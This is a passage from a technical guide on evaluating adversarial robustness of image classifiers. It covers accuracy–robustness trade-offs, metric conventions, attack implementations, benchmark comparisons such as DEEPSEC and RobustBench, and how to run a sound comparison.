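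Defences that reject suspicious images also reject some clean ones, so they need a further figure. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold becomes stricter.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. They constructed a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1.

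With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can move the average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign almost always wrong. The same budget barely affects the reliable feature, which is either +1 or −1.

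A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. To do better on clean data, it must sometimes let the weak features, which the attacker controls, overrule the reliable one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the clean error is δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy therefore has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the problem itself.

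For networks trained on real images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that image datasets do not resemble this problem. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class:

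| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance, test images | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 |
| Smallest distance, training images | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 |
| Budget | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

In every dataset, the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than twice the perturbation budget, although the SVHN training figure leaves out three mislabelled or very noisy images. If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate. It also stays correct under any change smaller than r, because the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

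However, their measurements cover only images in the datasets, and the gaps could contain unseen images of another class. Building the ideal classifier also requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies, so the proof that it exists gives little help in finding it.

Their experiments offer more practical evidence that current training methods are partly to blame. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 83.5% clean accuracy and 43.5% under ten-step PGD, but accuracy under attack on the training images was about 93%, so much of the resistance the network learned did not carry over to new images. On SVHN, adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. An ordinary SVHN network still had higher clean accuracy, at 95.9%.

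Recent theory also suggests that the loss of clean accuracy from robust training depends on how flexible the classifier is. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems in which the classifier may take any shape. Under certain conditions on the data, they proved that the decision regions of the most robust classifier differ from those of the most accurate one by a distance of at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. This limits how far the boundary moves, but does not directly limit how many images change label. Their result for finite data requires the number of samples to grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of input values. Ignoring constants, this is more than 10⁶⁰⁰ images for MNIST at ε = 0.3.

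The two positions are compatible because a classifier that is both robust and accurate may well exist for these datasets, even though no known training method finds it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

### The cost on CIFAR-10

Papers on defences usually report the defended network's clean accuracy but not that of a comparable undefended network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard, including 118 for CIFAR-10. He subtracted the clean accuracy of each of several undefended reference networks from that of the robust model. The references included the best published network of any kind and a network with the same architecture as the robust model, or the closest available. The last three rows give the average difference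 in percentage points.

| | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 98 | 20 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 91.79% |
| Mean robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 53.44% | 76.36% |
| Against the best undefended network | −12.01 | −7.71 |
| Against a matched architecture | −7.59 (96 models) | −3.50 (20 models) |
| Exact matches only | −7.92 (41 models) | −4.04 (9 models) |

(Some of the paper's figure captions conflict with its tables. One caption puts every L∞ model below 64% clean accuracy.)

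The matched comparison is the best guide to how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, but many of the matches are approximate. Across all four benchmarks that Bunzel covered, 94 of the 184 matches use a related architecture rather than the same one. For example, he compared networks with 70 layers and a width factor of 16 to an undefended network with 40 layers and a width factor of 8, which has 95.34% clean accuracy. The most robust L2 model, with 95.51%, therefore appears to have gained 0.17 points from its defence, but the reference network may just be too small. Restricting the comparison to exact matches makes the average loss of clean accuracy slightly larger for both norms.

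Bunzel took the reference accuracies from published work and did not retrain the networks, so differences in training recipes also affect the results. About a quarter of the L∞ models used extra training data, which may hide part of the loss in accuracy. The smaller loss under L2 fits his view that the L2 bound of 0.5 is the weaker threat, but the two groups contain different models.

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy does not show up as a simple pattern across published models. The ten most robust L∞ models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 6 points above the average for all 98. Larger networks and more data can raise both accuracies, so the clean accuracy lost to a defence only becomes clear when everything else stays the same.

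### Which images to count

Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 510 of those remain correct under attack. Its clean accuracy is 85% and its robust accuracy is 510/1,000 = 51%. A paper that counts only the images classified correctly before the attack would instead report 510/850 = 60%.

Sun and colleagues use this second figure, the "Success Defense Rate", to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. That is a reasonable aim, but the rate can rise when a model misclassifies difficult images before any attack, because those images are then excluded from the count. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results include an example. The last column is calculated from the other two.

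| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share of correct images surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 26.4% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4% | 22.1% | 24.1% |

The second network is better on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, yet it has the lower survival rate.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into natural error, the share of images that the model misclassifies without an attack, and boundary error, the share that it classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under attack. In the example with 1,000 images, the robust error of 49% consists of 15 points of natural error, which the survival rate leaves out, and 34 points of boundary error.

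Readers can convert a survival rate to robust accuracy by multiplying it by clean accuracy. For example, a survival rate of 0.60 and a clean accuracy of 0.85 give a robust accuracy of 0.51. The survival rate and clean accuracy must come from the same images, so if the attack used only the first 1,000 test images, clean accuracy should be measured on those 1,000 too.

Carlini and colleagues mention another convention, under which an attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. If 90 of the 150 misclassified images keep their wrong label under attack, this convention counts 510 + 90 = 600 successes for the defence, which again gives 60%. That figure measures how often predictions stay the same, including wrong ones.

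### Combining several attacks

Most evaluations run more than one attack, and there are several ways to summarise the results. In this small example, the model misclassifies image 5 even without an attack.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
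| 4 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The lowest score for a single attack is 40%, but only image 1 is classified correctly under all three attacks. An attacker can choose a different attack for each image, so 20% is the best estimate of robust accuracy. This per-image worst case is never higher than the lowest single score, and it is lower whenever another attack succeeds on an image that the strongest attack missed. Carlini and colleagues say the two are often close in practice, but still recommend the per-image figure.

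The average of the three scores is 60%, which does not represent any realistic attacker. The average also rises when the tester adds weak attacks. Adding two more attacks as weak as A would raise it to 68% but leave the per-image worst case at 20%.

Averaging can even reverse a ranking. *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (Fidel, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) tested three defences on CIFAR-10. Jacobian regularisation penalises a network whose outputs change quickly with the input. NsLoss penalises changes in individual neurons under random noise, and is meant to flatten the loss so that gradient-based attacks fail. The third defence combines both. The table gives accuracies under targeted attacks with an L2 budget of 3, six times the usual one. Its last two rows are calculated from the rest.

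| Attack | Undefended | Jacobian | NsLoss | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 2% | 68% | 90% | 74% |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 4% | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| Carlini–Wagner, more steps | 1% | 72% | 89% | 74% |
| PGD | 2% | 68% | 85% | 75% |
| HopSkipJump | 52% | 85% | 43% | 77% |
| Average | 12% | 77% | 79% | 75% |
| Lowest | 1% | 68% | 43% | 74% |

Ranking the defences by average score puts NsLoss first and the combination last, and ranking them by lowest score exactly reverses the order. Four of the five attacks use gradients, so the average mostly favours the defence that makes gradients useless. The NsLoss network does worse than the undefended one under HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted label.

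Even the lowest scores are probably too high. HopSkipJump left the undefended network with 52% accuracy, whereas Carlini–Wagner reduced it to 2%, so HopSkipJump was far from full strength in these tests. Untargeted Carlini–Wagner also reduced the Jacobian network's accuracy to 40%.

### Curves and distances

A single budget gives only one point on the accuracy–budget curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy and can only fall as the budget grows. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains networks on a mixture of clean images and attacks of several sizes. Two versions of the same CIFAR-10 network, differing in the weight given to clean images, had these accuracies:

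| Weight on clean images | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 94.2% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 69.4% | 48.3% |
| Higher | 94.6% | 88.5% | 82.3% | 68.9% | 46.6% |

The curves cross between 0 and 1/255, so neither version is better at every budget. The first version loses 25 points by 4/255 and another 21 by 8/255, and the second loses 26 and then 22. A paper reporting only clean accuracy and accuracy at 8/255 would not show where the curves cross or how much accuracy each version loses by 4/255.

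Khan and colleagues published full curves for six MNIST networks. The networks' clean accuracies were within 0.7 points of each other, but under PGD at about 0.2, accuracy fell to nearly zero for those without the Lipschitz defence, while the best defended network kept about 53%.

Plotting accuracy against the attack budget also helps reveal failed attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the budget until accuracy reaches zero, since an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. In Fidel and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the NsLoss network under targeted Carlini–Wagner was 90% at L2 budgets of both 3 and 10. Because accuracy did not fall when the budget more than tripled, the attack had almost certainly got stuck.

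The tester can draw the whole curve with a fixed-budget attack such as PGD by using binary search to find the smallest successful budget for each image. If a budget of 1 works and 0.5 fails, the next attempt uses 0.75.

When the threat model states a budget, robust accuracy at that budget is the right summary. When the attack has no limit, its success rate should be 100% and therefore says little, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance. Both can be read from the curve if images that the model already misclassifies count as distance 0. The median is the budget at which robust accuracy falls through 50%, and the mean is the area under the whole curve:

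$$\text{mean distance} = \int_0^\infty \text{RA}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon .$$

In the earlier example of five images with distances of 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0, the area is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.92, which equals the mean distance. Leaving out the misclassified image (distance 0) would raise the mean to 1.15, so the mean distance also depends on which images are counted.

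The median distance is safer than the mean when an attack fails on some images. The tester can treat the distances for those images as infinite, and the median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half. The mean would become infinite, and dropping the failures would remove the images on which the model looked most robust. The mean makes sense when the attack succeeds on every image and the size of the largest distances matters. Khan and colleagues report that, under the Carlini–Wagner attack, their defence raised the mean distance for one type of classifier from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST but left it at 0.194 on CIFAR-10.

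### Sampling error and repeated training

Attacks are slow, so many papers test only part of the test set. If robust accuracy on n randomly chosen images is p, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

When accuracy is near 50%, its 95% margin of error is plus or minus 4.4 percentage points for 500 test images, 3.1 for 1,000 and 1.0 for 10,000. Near 90%, it is 1.9 points for 1,000 images. Fidel and colleagues used 1,024 images in their untargeted tests, so differences of 2 or 3 points between their results may be due to chance.

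Comparing two defences on the same images is more precise than using different images, because only the images that exactly one defence classifies correctly affect the difference. Suppose defence A classifies 520 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and defence B classifies 490. With different random images for each defence, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of 4.4 points. With the same images, if A alone was correct on 50 and B alone on 20, the margin would be only about 1.6 points, and the difference would probably be real.

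This margin covers only the error from the choice of images. It does not include the error from a weak attack, which always makes the model look more robust than it is and doesn't shrink with more images.

The margin also doesn't account for variation between training runs. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so the same recipe produces networks with different accuracies. Khan and colleagues trained each model five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the training images for testing. Their defended prototype classifier averaged 76.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With 10,000 test images per run, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, so most of the spread came from training. A margin calculated from one trained network would have been much too narrow to describe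 the method's accuracy.

The variation can be far larger when training is unstable, as in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step PGD training, where only some runs collapsed. Reporting only the best run would hide this variation.

### Choosing when to stop training

Accuracy also changes during a single training run. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, so researchers can train for as long as they like. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight adjustments. It then declines while accuracy on attacked training images continues to rise. They called this robust overfitting, which is gradual, unlike catastrophic overfitting.

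They attacked networks with PGD throughout training and compared the best result with the average over the last five epochs. The figures below are their error rates converted to accuracy.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best | Final | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 points |
| SVHN | L∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
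| SVHN | L2 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 points |

The original table also gives a margin of 0.3 to 0.5 points for these final figures. This margin describes variation over those last five epochs, not across separate training runs, so it cannot show how much the figures would change if the network were retrained.

The choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, can change robust accuracy by 8 points, which is more than many claimed improvements. TRADES, a training method introduced by Zhang and colleagues, reportedly reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, and researchers had seen this as a substantial advance over plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. They then stopped plain PGD training at its best point and reached 57.7%, using the same architecture and a 20-step attack like the original one. Most of the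 apparent advantage of TRADES had come from comparing its early checkpoint with a fully trained PGD network.

Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoints for these best results by their accuracy on the test images. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky checkpoints, so the test set no longer gives an independent measurement. Choosing checkpoints on a validation set, a group of training images held out for this purpose, avoids this. With 1,000 validation images from CIFAR-10, they selected a checkpoint of a smaller network that had 53.1% test accuracy under attack, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test images.

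Choosing the checkpoint on test data gained only 0.2 points here, far less than the difference between stopping early and training to the end. A validation set of 1,000 images was large enough, even with a margin of error of about 3 points on any single score, because every checkpoint was tested on the same images and the decline was large. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images, but none alone improved much on early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping did clearly better, at 59.8%.

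## Why can scores from different papers rarely be compared?

Suppose one paper reports that its CIFAR-10 defence keeps 51% accuracy under an L2 attack at ε = 0.5, and another reports a median L2 distance of 0.61. The median means that half the images are still classified correctly at a budget of 0.61. The second defence's accuracy at 0.5 is therefore at least 50%, but it could be 80%, so the two defences may be almost equal or far apart. Cinà and colleagues name such mismatched measures as one reason why robustness results conflict, alongside faulty implementations of attacks and unequal amounts of computation. Even when papers use the same measure, attack and budget, their code and training methods may differ.

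### One attack, several programs

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six public libraries and from the attack developers' own code. They ran these on five CIFAR-10 networks and some of them on four ImageNet networks. An attack gets an optimality score of 100% if it matches the best result from any of the attacks on every image.

The benchmark wraps the network in a counter to enforce the limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image without editing the attack code. After the 2,000th pass, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack runs to its end but finds no further adversarial examples. The benchmark also keeps the best adversarial example found during the run, whereas some libraries return only the last one.

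Fixed-budget attacks don't produce a distance, so the benchmark runs them ten times with different values of ε. Under L2, it starts with ε at 1, doubles it after a failure and halves it after a success. After at least one failure and one success, it uses binary search between the failing and succeeding values. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes.

This explains why, in the benchmark's L1 tests on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored 26%. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points, and the original starts from one. If each of the ten runs was meant to take 200 passes, five starts could use up to 1,000 per run, and ART would reach the limit after two runs, before the search had tried small budgets.

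The 26% is therefore a poor measure of ART's code in general. A tester who attacks at one fixed ε without a compute limit would usually do better with five starts than with one. But a paper that reports only "we used APGD" omits the setting that caused most of this gap.

The L2 scores for the same attack show where the damage falls:

| CIFAR-10 network | Original code | AdvLib | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
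| Undefended | 97.9% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| Certified defence | 81.1% | 70.6% | 59.0% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 96.6% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Obfuscated gradients | 92.8% | 95.8% | 52.8% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.0% | 95.7% | 54.3% |

ART's version is 2 points behind the original on the undefended network, but 42 points behind on the network trained with extra data. A tester using ART's version under this limit would measure the undefended network's robustness almost correctly but overstate the defended network's, so the defence would seem to help more than it does.

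Batch size can also affect scores. When Cinà and colleagues attacked 128 images at a time, the L2 version of APGD in a third library, TorchAttacks, made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its recorded success rate against the undefended network was 5.2%, which is probably the network's error rate on unmodified images. Its optimality scores of 56% to 71% are hard to reconcile with an attack that computed no gradients. The same library's L∞ version of APGD, run on one image at a time, was among the best implementations.

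Using the developers' own code is no safeguard either. On ImageNet under L2, the original APGD scored 36.2% and AdvLib's version scored 95.9%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits.

A bug in a defence's own evaluation code can distort comparisons even more. Sabre's developers reported that their CIFAR-10 defence cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%, compared with the state of the art on RobustBench at an L∞ budget of 8/255. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced this result to gradient masking caused by a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's developers then added a new component, but the revised code contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought accuracy below the baseline's.

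### Training details as large as the claimed gains

New defences often add to adversarial training, and their developers claim a few points of extra robust accuracy, but ordinary training choices can have a larger effect. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the training settings used for many such methods and found them highly inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, a slightly different weight decay (the penalty on large weights) could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%.

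In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 8.2 points lower when training ran to the end than when it stopped at the best checkpoint. Among their early-stopped networks, the larger one reached 56.8%, about 3.5 points more than the smaller. A network that also trained on extra unlabelled images reached 59.8%.

Most of TRADES's apparent lead over plain PGD training came from a difference in when training stopped. Ruling this out for a new loss term requires training the same network with the same settings but without that term.

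Clean accuracy has the same problem. In Bunzel's list of undefended CIFAR-10 networks, an 18-layer residual network scores 93.02% and a wider one with 28 layers scores 96.0%. A defence tested on the second network starts with a 3-point advantage.

### The DEEPSEC case

One way to avoid these difficulties is to re-implement many attacks and defences and test them together. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) did this with 16 attacks and 13 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini later called the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading" in a conference poster.

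The most serious error that Carlini (2019) lists in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* is that Ling and colleagues ran their attacks only on a separately trained, undefended network. They saved the resulting adversarial examples and tested each defended network on them. Their paper described the setting as white-box, but no attack computed a gradient of a defended network. The scores therefore measure only how well adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, and a defence can block transfer without being robust.

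The attacks themselves were weaker than they should have been. On an undefended MNIST network at ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC reported these success rates:

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's version on the same network |
| Basic iterative method (repeated FGSM) | 75.6% | 100% in earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% in earlier work |

Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, and the attack's success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. FGSM involves no randomness once the network and images are fixed, so a spread this wide suggested a problem. The DEEPSEC paper gave no error bars, and many of the differences between its attacks were too small to distinguish from this variation.

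DEEPSEC also used a weak version of PGD training. Mądry and colleagues trained a large network for 83 epochs on adversarial examples only, while DEEPSEC trained a small network for 20 epochs and mixed in clean images. DEEPSEC found that a simpler form of adversarial training did better than this weak version.

Another error made weak attacks look strong. DEEPSEC tested defences only on the adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network. An attack that takes a single step towards the class the network rates least likely had fooled it on 134 of 1,000 images, while the iterated version had fooled it on all 1,000. Against the PGD-trained network, DEEPSEC reported success rates of 39% for the single-step attack and 16.3% for the iterated one, which made the weaker attack seem more than twice as effective. But these percentages have different denominators. The single-step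 attack fooled the defended network on about 52 images and the iterated attack on 163, about three times as many. In an earlier draft, Carlini noted that the table's averages made FGSM look like the best attack.

DEEPSEC also averaged each defence's scores over all the attacks, with 50% of the weight on L∞ attacks, 45% on L2 and 5% on L0, which counts changed pixels. An average of 60% would mean that an attacker who picked a norm at random with those odds, then picked one of its attacks at random, would fail 60% of the time. DEEPSEC tested several defences against attacks that their developers had never claimed they could resist. For example, PGD training on CIFAR-10 was designed for L∞ changes up to 0.031, but DEEPSEC tested it at 0.1 and 0.2, and with other norms.

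Some L∞ budgets went up to 0.6, more than enough to turn any image grey. In one MNIST table, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2. Every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6, so this result can only come from a failing attack.

Carlini had raised the main objection on the project's GitHub page before the conference, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). The repository's owner replied that the paper openly assumed an attacker who knows the model but not that a defence may be present. The owner added that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. Users who wanted to attack a defended network could load its file in place of the undefended one.

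The point about skill does not justify the design, although it is fair and also troubles specialists who compare tailored attacks. Running an unmodified PGD attack on the defended network takes no special skill, and the owner said the software could do it for most of the defences. Carlini answered that a study limited to transferred examples should say so in its abstract and conclusions, instead of calling all the defences "more or less effective". A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work against white-box attacks.

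By November 2024 the project's page announced that the code had been reorganised for readability, with no mention of the critique.

### Baselines that go out of date

One-step adversarial training looked good against FGSM in 2014, but in 2017 Mądry and colleagues showed that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had no accuracy under PGD. In 2019, DEEPSEC's CIFAR-10 table highlighted the same method as the defence with the best average, because DEEPSEC used a weaker test. Anyone who took a baseline from that table would have copied a ranking that stronger attacks had already overturned.

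Even a sound baseline's scores go out of date. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for PGD training under 20 steps of PGD. Athalye and colleagues listed the method at 47% in 2018, and the reported figure for the public network was still 47.0% when Croce and Hein re-tested it in 2020 with AutoAttack, which lowered it to 44.0%. In the same year, Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% under PGD with the same training method by using a different network and stopping training early.

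The copied 47% therefore overstates how robust that network is. A new defence that scores 45% under AutoAttack would seem worse, although it beats the same network under the same attack. The 47% also understates what the method can do, so another defence that scores 52% under PGD would seem 5 points better, although well-tuned PGD training beats it.

Baselines for clean accuracy can be wrong. In Bunzel's comparison, an incorrect reference value for an 18-layer network once made a robust model appear 21.08 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. Correcting the reference to 93.02% removed the apparent gain. A difference that large is easy to spot, but an error of 2 points would probably have gone unnoticed.

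### RobustBench

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up in 2020, removes several of these problems. It holds the trained networks, so nobody has to rebuild a defence from its description. It tests every network in a track with AutoAttack, using the same budget and the same test images. It lists clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, and records the architecture, the year, and whether training used extra data. If someone later finds a stronger attack on an entry, the leaderboard can show the lower robust accuracy.

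Croce and colleagues restricted the kinds of defence they accept so that one standard attack would be reasonably reliable. A network must give the same output each time for the same image, have gradients that are generally not zero, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude many of the randomised and input-processing defences that have most often passed weak tests.

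In July 2026, Bunzel catalogued 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 L∞ track and 20 in the L2 track. The leading L∞ entry, a residual network with 94 layers and a width factor of 16, had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.0% robust accuracy under the same attack, so the 31-point difference is a real difference between the two trained networks.

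It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from any one idea. RobustBench fixes the test but lets developers choose the size of the network, the training data and the length of training. The leading network is far larger than the one from 2017. To compare methods, a reader has to find entries that share an architecture and a dataset, and many methods have no matching entry.

The leaderboard also has only four adversarial tracks, which cover CIFAR-10 under L∞ and L2, and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet under L∞. It has no track for MNIST or SVHN, so papers on those datasets still have no common table. Each track uses a single budget, so it doesn't show whether one defence overtakes another at a different budget. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the July 2026 catalogue date from 2024, so a recent defence that claims to beat the leaderboard may be compared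 with two-year-old networks.

The scores also depend on how well AutoAttack works against each defence. A defence that uses "dummy" classes had 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Yu and colleagues reduced this to 29.5% with a tailored attack. The AutoAttack score would have put the defence above the 53.44% average for the 98 L∞ models.

### Two tables side by side

For tests under FGSM on all three small datasets, a reader might turn to the Parseval evaluation of 2017 by Cisse and colleagues and to the 2026 comparison by John and Behmanush. Both report clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, for several networks and attack strengths. These are the CIFAR-10 and SVHN results for three of the networks, all trained without adversarial examples:

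| Dataset | Network | Clean | Highest under FGSM | Lowest under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard, 2017 | 95.6% | 90.2% | 67.2% |
| | Parseval, 2017 | 96.3% | 93.0% | 69.1% |
| | ResNet50, 2026 | 92.4% | 48.2% | 23.0% |
| SVHN | Standard, 2017 | 98.4% | 97.0% | 88.1% |
| | Parseval, 2017 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 88.5% |
| | ResNet50, 2026 | 95.3% | 68.3% | 36.2% |

On SVHN, the Parseval network's lowest figure is 52 points above ResNet50's. Taken at face value, a defence from 2017 is far more robust than a modern undefended network. But the standard network from 2017 has no defence either, and it leads ResNet50 by almost as much. The gap must come from something else, and the two evaluations differ in nearly every respect:

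| | Cisse and colleagues | John and Behmanush |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test a defence against a standard network | Compare three undefended networks |
| Starting point | Trained on the dataset itself | Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned |
| Unit of attack strength | Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels | ε |
| Range of ε, 0-to-1 scale | About 0.002 to 0.011 | 0.001 to 0.5, if ε is on this scale |
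| Range of SNR | 50 to 33 | About 54 to 0, on the same assumption |
| Pixel scale | SVHN divided by 255, CIFAR-10 standardised | Unclear |
| Published figures | One for each of four strengths | Lowest and highest over the whole range |
| MNIST results | Fully connected networks, in a graph only | The same three networks as elsewhere, in a table |
| Check with a stronger attack | None | PGD, with signs that it failed |

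(The conversions between ε and SNR assume images with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5.)

The lowest figures are the least comparable. ResNet50's lowest figure presumably comes from ε = 0.5, which lets the attacker turn every image grey. The strongest attack on the Parseval network was about 45 times smaller. This difference in attack size alone could account for the 52-point gap between them.

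The highest figures come from attacks of more similar size, with an ε of about 0.002 in 2017 and presumably 0.001 in 2026. On SVHN, the 2026 attack lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 27.0 points and the 2017 attack lowered the standard network's by only 1.4, although the weaker 2026 attack should have done less harm.

The suspicious noise results in John and Behmanush's table make a fault in the procedure a more likely explanation than unusual fragility in fine-tuned ImageNet networks. Even at its best, ResNet50 lost 23.6 points on SVHN under random noise. If the same fault affected the FGSM test, only about 3 of the 27 points lost in that test are due to FGSM.

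## What does a sound comparison look like, step by step?

A sound comparison puts both defences through the same test. The best known guide to such a test is the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019. They included each item because it would have revealed the mistake in several flawed evaluations they knew of. They also warn against following the list mechanically and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, and one of the strongest defences of the time, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, does not satisfy them all.

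### Fixing the rules and the networks

The tester first writes down the norm, the budgets and the pixel scale. The usual L∞ and L2 budgets are 0.3 and 1.5 on MNIST, and 8/255 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. SVHN has no standard budgets, so the tester can use the CIFAR-10 values. The tester can also add smaller ones, since an L2 budget of 0.5 may already be large for SVHN.

A sound comparison tests each norm at more than one budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained the same small network with PGD at two budgets on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in MNIST's format. Under attack at ε = 0.1, the two versions had 73.0% and 75.3% accuracy. At ε = 0.2 they had 8.4% and 68.2%, so a comparison at 0.1 alone would have missed a 60-point difference. Durgule also concludes that smooth, similar loss curves during an attack do not indicate similar robustness. That may be true, but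 these curves came from attacks at 0.1, where the two versions were about equally robust.

Next, the tester trains four networks with the same architecture, one with each of the two defences, one with plain PGD training and one with no defence. All four use the same training images, including the same selection from SVHN's extra digits, and the same stopping rule. If only the developers' finished networks are available, the test compares those two networks and provides little evidence about the two methods.

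For defences that include network changes not meant to add robustness, Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing the protective parts and attacking what remains. If the stripped network still looks robust, something unrelated to the defence is probably blocking the attack. For published baselines, they recommend using the lowest accuracy anyone has measured.

### Choosing and tuning the attacks

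The 2019 checklist recommends starting with PGD for L∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack for L2. According to AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues built to help testers choose attacks, DDN and APGD are now better first choices for L2 when computing time is limited.

The other attacks should work differently from PGD. Repeated FGSM adds almost nothing to it, but a gradient-free attack, or examples transferred from the undefended network, can expose gradient masking. FGSM stays in the table as a check on PGD. The attack used in training should never be the only test. A defence with a processing step, randomness or extra outputs also needs testing with an adaptive attack.

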